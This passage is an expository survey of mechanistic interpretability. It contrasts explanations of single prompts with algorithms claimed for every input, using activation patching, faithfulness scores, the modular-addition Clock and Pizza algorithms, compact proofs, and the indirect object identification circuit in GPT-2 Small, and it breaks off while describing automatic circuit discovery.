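# Prompt-specific mechanisms and input-general algorithms in explanations of neural networks

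## Explaining one run, one task or every input

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's millions or billions of weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network carries out, and researchers have to reconstruct it. Their explanations vary in scope. A prompt-specific mechanism is the computation that produced a model's output on one input. An input-general algorithm is a description of the computation that is supposed to hold for every input in a stated set. Much published work falls between the two and reports what a network does on average over a task distribution, meaning a set of inputs together with their frequencies.

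GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word after the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They usually explain it by saying that the model finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Whether this explanation is true depends a good deal on which prompts it is meant to cover.

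### One forward pass

GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The text first becomes tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total for each token position. The layers then run in order. Each layer has several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of these components takes in the current vectors, computes an output vector and adds it to the stream.

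Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a score for each pair of a destination token d and a source token s. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) writes this score as x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where x_d and x_s are the residual vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. The softmax function turns the scores for all sources into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds information from the sources to position d in those proportions. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, using a layer of simple nonlinear units called neurons.

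Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, in the space of activations. Many authors use the word only for directions with a human-readable meaning, such as "this name has appeared before". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use it for the direction or subspace itself and say that its meaning needs separate evidence.

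After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the prompt above, the natural measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out. The logit difference also suits the network's additive structure. If a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one, it adds one to the difference regardless of the other components. Probabilities don't add in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

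### Circuits, patching and ablation

Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of earlier ones. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with a node for each attention head and MLP and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into a later component. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges claimed to be responsible for a behaviour.

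A prompt circuit comes from a single prompt, while a task circuit combines evidence from many prompts of one task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to find a task circuit. Researchers score each edge by its effect on the output for each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep enough of the top-ranked edges for the circuit to recover a target share of the model's performance on held-out prompts (generally at least 80%).

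The basic tool for measuring an effect is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation, say the output of one MLP, with the saved value.
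3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The Louvre prompt is the counterfactual input, a changed version of the original that supplies activations for comparison or replacement. The choice of counterfactual determines which components the experiment can find. Changing the landmark identifies components that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian would identify components that handle the language and might not identify those that handle the landmark. A component that behaves the same way on both prompts will appear irrelevant even if the answer depends on it.

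The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose component C gives the right output only when A and B both have their correct values. Copying the correct value of A into a run on the counterfactual prompt changes nothing, since B is still wrong. Copying the wrong value of A into a run on the original prompt breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough by itself, the first patch repairs the output and the second does no harm. So a null result in one direction is weak evidence that a component plays no part.

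Ablation means removing a component's contribution, but the later layers still need some vector in its place, so the experimenter has to pick a substitute. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe several options in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, so it is the same operation as activation patching. Another method adds random noise to the token vectors and uses the component's value from that corrupted run.

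Mean and resample ablation erase whatever varies across the comparison inputs and preserve whatever stays constant. If all the comparison prompts also call for a name, the ablation preserves the mechanism that makes a name likely, and the experiment isolates the choice between names. Zero ablation removes both the varying and the constant information. It uses no comparison inputs, but zero is still an arbitrary baseline and may be a state that no input ever produces.

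### The faithfulness score

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's performance is left. Rai and colleagues write the score as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the metric, for instance the logit difference. G is the full model, so m(G) is the metric on an ordinary run. C is the circuit, so m(C) is the metric when only the circuit responds to the real prompt and everything else takes its values from the counterfactual input. The empty circuit ∅ takes all of its values from the counterfactual input, so m(∅) is the floor. The denominator is the whole change in the metric that the real prompt brings about, and the numerator is the part of that change that the circuit reproduces.

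Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 in favour of "Mary". In the counterfactual prompt, Mary buys the flowers, so the difference there is negative, at −1.0. Ablating everything outside the circuit gives a difference of 2.2. The score is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8.

Suppose the full model's 3.0 is the sum of components that contribute 4.0 in favour of "Mary" and one head that subtracts 1.0. Heads that consistently reduce support for the right answer do occur in real circuits. Suppose also that this head contributes nothing on the counterfactual prompt. A circuit that includes everything except this head reaches 4.0, and its score is 5.0 / 4.0 = 1.25. The score is above 1 because the circuit leaves out a head that lowers the full model's result. A score below zero means the circuit does worse than the floor.

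A score of exactly 1 can be more misleading, because a circuit that omits both the negative head and a helpful component that contributes 1.0 gets a perfect score despite the two errors. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem of negative components unsolved. A metric that compares the full output distributions penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

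The score can also become extreme when its denominator is small. On one multiple-choice marketing question, Wu and Barez found a metric of −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the counterfactual and 0.10 for the circuit, which gives a score of 2.15. They propose a bounded alternative that treats overshooting and undershooting alike, and it gives the same circuit 0. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied the distance of the score from 1 on single prompts. For one prompt, the distance was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. They traced the extreme values mostly to prompts on which the full model's change in the metric was close to zero, and they regard these values as largely an artefact of the division.

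### Three readings of one sentence

*GPT-2 Small finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over.*

**As a claim about one run**, this says that these steps took place when the model processed the prompt about John, Mary and the flowers. What happens on other prompts is beside the point. The evidence is a set of interventions on that run, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give the quantity. The effect of a component e on input x, with counterfactual input x′, is

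S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here Y is the output metric and M_e(x) is the activation of e on input x. The formula compares the run on x with e patched to the same run without the patch. For a fixed pair of inputs, anyone with access to the weights can compute the effect exactly.

Joshi and colleagues sound much less confident. They place claims about what would have happened in a single case on the top rung of the causal ladder, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions by the evidence they require, and call such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. I don't think the two papers conflict. Once someone has run a patch, its result is known, but we can't tell from that result whether the patch undid "drop the repeated name" or changed something else that happened to move the output by the same amount.

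Some methods don't need a second prompt. Franco and colleagues, for example, trace a circuit from one forward pass. For a head that attends strongly to some token, they split the incoming vectors into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. In their calculation, they subtract the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then repeat the process further upstream. This still compares the original vector with a version that has a piece removed. It also does not identify which of several sufficient components actually caused the answer, which is harder to determine when a network has backup components.

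**As a claim about a task distribution**, the sentence means that the model generally solves prompts of this type in this way. The relevant quantity is the average of S(e, x, x′) over pairs of inputs from the distribution, which researchers estimate from a finite sample. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, the average may not describe any of them.

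Such a claim isn't complete until it names four things.

Activation patching supports conclusions only about the prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly. On refusals, Joshi and colleagues accept that an intervention "changes refusal under tested conditions" but reject the conclusion that this result extends to novel jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Novel jailbreaks would be unseen inputs, meaning inputs outside the set on which researchers found the explanation.

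Whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on the counterfactual inputs, or whatever else supplies the replacement values. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of previous characters that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which the program uses. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation of this edge changes nothing and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the edge is included. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth when scoring three automatic discovery methods. Those methods use or approximate resample ablation, and they seemed to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

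A circuit's score depends on the metric, including the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's change in logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The circuit is off by 0.4 both times. Averaging over the prompts before dividing the circuit's change by the model's gives a score of 1.0, while dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 2.95. The choice between probability and logit difference also matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL during factual recall and found more of the effect at the last token of the subject when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

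The *tolerance* is how close to 1 the score has to be, and whether it has to be that close on average or on each prompt. A circuit that scores 0.2 on half the prompts and 1.8 on the other half averages 1 but is off by 0.8 on every prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

With these details filled in, the sentence is much clumsier, but someone could now check the claim. On prompts drawn in equal shares from fifteen listed templates, the components that the researchers credit with finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other recover, on average, between 80% and 120% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference when all other components take their values from prompts with three unrelated names.

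If the sentence is **a claim about every input in a stated set**, a single exception makes it false. Testing a sample can reveal an exception but can't prove that there are none. If the set is finite, every member can in principle be tested. For example, fifteen templates, two orders for the names and a list of 100 names give 297,000 prompts, which is a manageable number of runs. The result would cover only those prompts, not prompts made from a sixteenth template.

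Infinite sets need a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit as input-robust when

‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

In this condition, f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, Z is the set of inputs, α is the fixed replacement for everything outside the circuit, and δ is the tolerance. To check the condition, the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network so both receive the same input. They then run a verifier on the combined network, which is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the difference between the two outputs.

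They tested this on image classifiers, with Z as small continuous neighbourhoods around the sample images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that met the tolerance on sampled inputs also met it over the whole neighbourhood. Circuits found with the verifier in the loop always met it and were only slightly larger, but each took between three and fifty minutes to find on average, compared with a fraction of a second without the verifier. They also held the image fixed and let the replacement values range over a continuous set. In that test, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the tolerance.

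Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantee also covers only the circuit's output, which could match the full model's everywhere in Z even if the circuit computes it differently from the way a researcher has described. Establishing an input-general algorithm also requires matching the steps inside the network to the steps of the description.

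## Modular addition checked on every input

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. With 113 as the modulus, 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The inputs are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 of them, and researchers can run a small network on every one. Any doubt that remains about an explanation then can't come from untested inputs.

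Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The input is the three tokens "a", "b" and "=", and the output is a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained the network on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right while still failing on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

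### The algorithm, step by step

The network first places each number on a set of circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding (the vector for the token) holds the cosine and sine of that angle. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The second step finds the position of a + b on each circle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

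cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention heads can do this because they multiply attention weights by the information they copy. Two of the four heads produce such products, each at a single frequency, while the other two mostly amplify the waves. The MLP completes the multiplication.

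The third step gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This is a weighted sum of values the network already has, so the output weights can compute it directly. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network then adds the scores from the five frequencies.

Take 70 + 60 at frequency 14, where each unit is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. The cosine and sine for 70 are −0.468 and −0.884, and for 60 they are −0.914 and 0.405. The identities give

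cosine: (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79

sine: (−0.884)(−0.914) + (−0.468)(0.405) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

which is the position of 130 on this circle, and also the position of 17. The scores for 17 and for two wrong answers are:

| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
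| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 is almost indistinguishable from 17 (25 scores 0.998 before rounding), but frequency 35 rules out 25. The highest-scoring wrong answers overall are 1 and 33, both at about 2.6. The table weights the frequencies equally, while the real network weights them somewhat differently.

The scores depend only on a + b − c, so the right answer beats the runner-up by the same margin of 2.4 on all 12,769 sums. An input-general algorithm makes it possible to know this without running every sum, provided that the network carries out the algorithm.

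### What the ablations cover

Nanda and colleagues checked the weights first. The map from the MLP's neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies w, with a remainder under 0.55% of the map's size. Along each of the ten matching directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

They then removed or replaced parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A perfect score is zero, and uniform guessing scores 4.73. The network's original loss on the test sums was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, while removing those ten and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with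 wave formulas increased the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they decomposed the logits into waves over all 12,769 sums and kept only the components at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

This last ablation doesn't depend on a choice of comparison dataset, because a wave averages to zero over the complete set of inputs, so deleting it is equivalent to mean ablation over all of them. Averaging the loss also hides little. Even if a single test sum accounted for the network's entire loss, the network would still give the right answer to that sum a probability above 99%.

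The fit is still imperfect. The formula for the logits explains 95% of their variance, and the ablated network does better than the original, so the original contains something that the description leaves out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects more specifically that Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products come out of the MLP, but not how its neurons compute them. It proposes that the neurons jointly approximate an integral.

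The key frequencies differ from one trained network to another. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points, and each used three or four frequencies (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31). Removing the key frequencies raised the loss above 6 in all four.

A network's mechanism can even change while its answers stay the same. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums, and deleting the key frequencies did little damage to its performance on them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the same deletion did more and more damage, although the loss on the training sums stayed flat. The network was moving from memorised answers to the wave algorithm on sums it already got right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such measures are limited because researchers derive them from the finished network and then apply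 them to earlier stages.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. The constant attention weights were the same for every input, so that network's heads could not multiply. Both networks got every sum right and arranged the numbers on circles.

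The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. Their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8, so finding the line gives the answer. Midpoints on both sides of the centre count equally, which takes an absolute value, and ReLU neurons (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) compute absolute values easily. The weakness is opposite numbers. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 10. The logit formulas show the difference:

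Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Several circles with different frequencies compensate for this, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the constant-attention network, keeping one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

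Zhong and colleagues identified the algorithms from the logits and the gradients (how much each logit responds to small changes in the inputs). When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher with no other hypothesis to compare might have accepted the Clock formula as a decent fit.

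So checking the answer to every input can't distinguish the two algorithms. The sizes of the logits can, but only because the Pizza algorithm happens to affect them in a visible way. The networks also weren't limited to these two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found a fairly sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza, along with networks that may combine them. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

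Researchers dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups' sets overlap at the correct answer. In a Pizza network with modulus 59, for example, the neurons at frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Clock and Pizza can both fit this description and still be different, because it leaves out the step where Clock multiplies and Pizza averages. A claim about a network's algorithm should therefore specify its level of detail as well as the inputs it covers.

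### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of the network makes a shorter proof possible. They studied Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, on sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

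In these networks, the head attends much more to larger numbers (each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4) and copies whatever it attends to. To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a number from the weights, and proved that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. For the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the programs substitute whichever values would hurt performance most, a method they call pessimal ablation. The result therefore doesn't depend on a choice of comparison inputs.

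One of the proofs splits the network into its separate paths and uses the fact that softmax forms a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simplified sequences, with at most three distinct numbers each, it must be right on every sequence built from them. Shorter proofs also use the account of attention. They approximate the whole table of attention scores by a single pattern, the size of the number attended to, and bound the leftovers. These are average results over the 151 networks:

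| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Simplified sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also avoid checking every triple of numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| As above, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the bound falls steeply. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds and explained more of the network. Among proofs that used the single-pattern approximation, the bound was generally tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to that pattern, so the bound partly measures how faithful the explanation is. It also depends on the skill of whoever wrote the proof, since the last two rows concern the same networks and differ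 only in a piece of algebra.

### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that obeys a few simple laws. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks on a harder group operation, which combines two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects by applying one after the other. Two earlier research teams had explained networks of this kind, but their explanations disagreed.

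In the new explanation, each rearrangement shuffles a small set of vectors, for example five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions, and each neuron handles one pair of them. Because this scheme is symmetric, the idealised network's margin for the right answer is identical on all 14,400 inputs, so one forward pass is enough to find it. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. An input is proven correct when the margin is larger than this bound.

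The check took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks deviated from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties identified in the two earlier explanations, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the deviations.

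One of those earlier explanations holds that each neuron responds identically to whole blocks of rearrangements. Turned into a proof, it gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its proponents had supported it with causal interventions. The new team repeated these on a network where the explanation could not hold, and the results still appeared to support it. In this setting, then, interventions that agree with an explanation are weak evidence for it. The team also cautions that a bound of zero does not necessarily mean an explanation is wrong, since the proof may be needlessly pessimistic.

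Even when a circuit provably matches a network, a different circuit may match it too, an ambiguity similar to that between Clock and Pizza. Hadad and colleagues, whose verified image circuits hold over whole neighbourhoods of inputs, give the example of a toy network that takes two binary inputs and combines the outputs of six components with exclusive-or. The network always outputs the second input. One component does this alone, and so does a separate pair, in which one component outputs the first input and the other outputs the exclusive-or of both inputs. Both circuits match the full network on all four inputs, though they share no components. The single component is the smallest circuit, but its size is not evidence of how the network reaches its output.

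### Why language models are out of reach

The first obstacle to an exhaustive test is the number of inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of exactly ten tokens, and the model accepts prompts of up to 1,024. Restricting the claim to a short list of prompts, such as all two-digit sums in one fixed wording, makes an exhaustive test possible, but only for that list.

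A proof of accuracy also needs a definition of the right answer for every input. Max-of-K has one, but most text has no single correct next word, so someone would first have to state formally which property the proof should establish.

Errors can also accumulate across the dozens of layers in a language model, and Gross and colleagues already had trouble bounding them with one layer. The attention scores in their networks come from a product of four matrices. Approximating the finished product by one pattern caused little error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was useless. The real errors mostly don't combine that way, but a proof has to show why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation. They suggest settling for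 estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

People have also written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper tries to derive proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations from a few active features shared across layers. In its tests, the reconstruction became less accurate in deeper layers, and a proof about the original model must also account for that error.

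The neighbourhood checks of Hadad and colleagues are already slow on small image networks, and they suit text less well than images. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a word's vector correspond to no word. A guarantee over a small region around a prompt would therefore cover many inputs that don't correspond to any text, and could easily miss the same prompt with one word changed.

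## The indirect object circuit and the dataset it was found on

GPT-2 Small accepts too many inputs for an exhaustive test, so explanations of it rest on samples of prompts. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. For the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, Wang and colleagues attribute three steps to the model:

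1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They generated their prompts from 15 templates, not all about giving (one is "Then, John and Mary had a long argument. Afterwards John said to"). They filled these with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, each a single token. On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

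That figure covers only the choice between two names. On average the right name received 49% of the probability, so other words took a large share. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own set of these prompts and treats about 80% as normal. The gap probably comes mostly from that paper's stricter scoring. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the names, but it explains little about why the model expects a name at all.

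### Seven classes of attention head

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers, and the circuit contains 26 of them. Researchers label them by layer and head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching, a version of activation patching that isolates the direct effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver):

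1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its original value.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the change in logit difference.

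They began with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. From the last token, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. The next step was to look for heads that steer the attention of these three, and then for heads that feed those. The search produced seven classes:

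| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and give the same signal as the Duplicate Token heads |
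| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from John |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Copy the name mainly when the Name Movers are missing |

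The second step of the algorithm, removing the repeated name, is a simplification of what the S-Inhibition heads do. Their output carries two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' output from altered prompts. An inverted name signal marks Mary as the repeated name, and an inverted position signal points to the place where Mary stood. These were the resulting logit differences:

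| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is roughly 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 or −1 for the position signal and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the name signal. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal, so the circuit mostly directs attention away from a place in the sentence rather than from a particular name.

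Wang and colleagues found some evidence for the roles of individual heads outside the templates by feeding the model random tokens repeated in the same order. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the current token, and 2.2 and 4.11 were the top two for attending to the previous token. Two of the four Induction heads also acted as induction heads on this input. These tests cover only single heads, so they don't show that the heads combine in the same way on other text.

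The description also covers only attention. Wang and colleagues kept every MLP in place when they tested the circuit, and they left the role of the MLPs to future work. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and removing all the later ones together brings it down to −1.1.

### What the 87% depends on

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its mean activation over a comparison set, in which three unrelated names fill the same templates ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to"). They computed a separate mean for each template to preserve information about grammar.

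The choice of comparison set determines how much of the task the circuit has to perform. In the ordinary prompts, some name always occurs twice. Ablating with averages over those prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, so the circuit would not have to compute that part of the solution. Averaging over prompts with three different names removes this information, so the circuit must detect the repetition itself.

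The circuit reached a mean logit difference of 3.10, 87% of the model's 3.56. This ratio does not subtract a baseline, unlike the faithfulness score that later work adopted. A smaller circuit, with 13 of the 26 heads, did about as well. To tell such circuits apart, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether their logit differences stayed close. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. So the model has routes to the answer that the circuit lacks.

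Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test in 2024 with different settings:

| Original setting | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate edges between components | Much higher |
| Mean over three-name prompts | Value from a single three-name prompt | Lower |
| Ablate only where the circuit's token positions require it | Ablate at every token position | Lower |
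| About seven comparison prompts per template | More comparison prompts | Higher |
| Average over prompts, then divide | Divide on each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Even the order of the names in the template mattered. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, with an interquartile range as wide as 50 percentage points and a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these alternatives are easier to justify than others. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. Under this test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%, which means that the connections they left out reduce the logit difference on balance. Other settings have no obviously correct choice. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task,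 and suspect that if Wang and colleagues had used a different method in 2022, they might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm.

The comparison input also affects which heads a search finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting the second "John". One replaced it with "Mary", which gives another normal prompt with the opposite answer. The other added random noise to its token vector. They patched one head at a time on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. With the probability of the right name as the metric, swapping names detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads, one of the three Name Movers and neither of the two main Duplicate Token heads. Noise detected two S-Inhibition heads, no Name Movers and one Duplicate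 Token head.

Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it helps on ordinary prompts. Its attention to the earlier "John" largely vanished under the noise, probably because a head in the first layer receives the noisy vector directly. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping names instead of adding noise. They also recommend logit difference as the metric, since probability can miss heads that make the right answer less likely. With either kind of corruption, patching single heads recovered far less than the whole circuit. Every head it found was in the circuit, so the experiments support the list of heads more than any particular method of finding it.

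### Letting edge scores choose the circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by inspecting attention patterns and following effects back by hand. Since then, researchers have automated much of the search. Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Start at the output and go backwards through the edges of the network.
2. Replace the activation on one edge with its value from the counterfactual prompt.
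3. Delete the edge if the output hardly changes, and keep it otherwise.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

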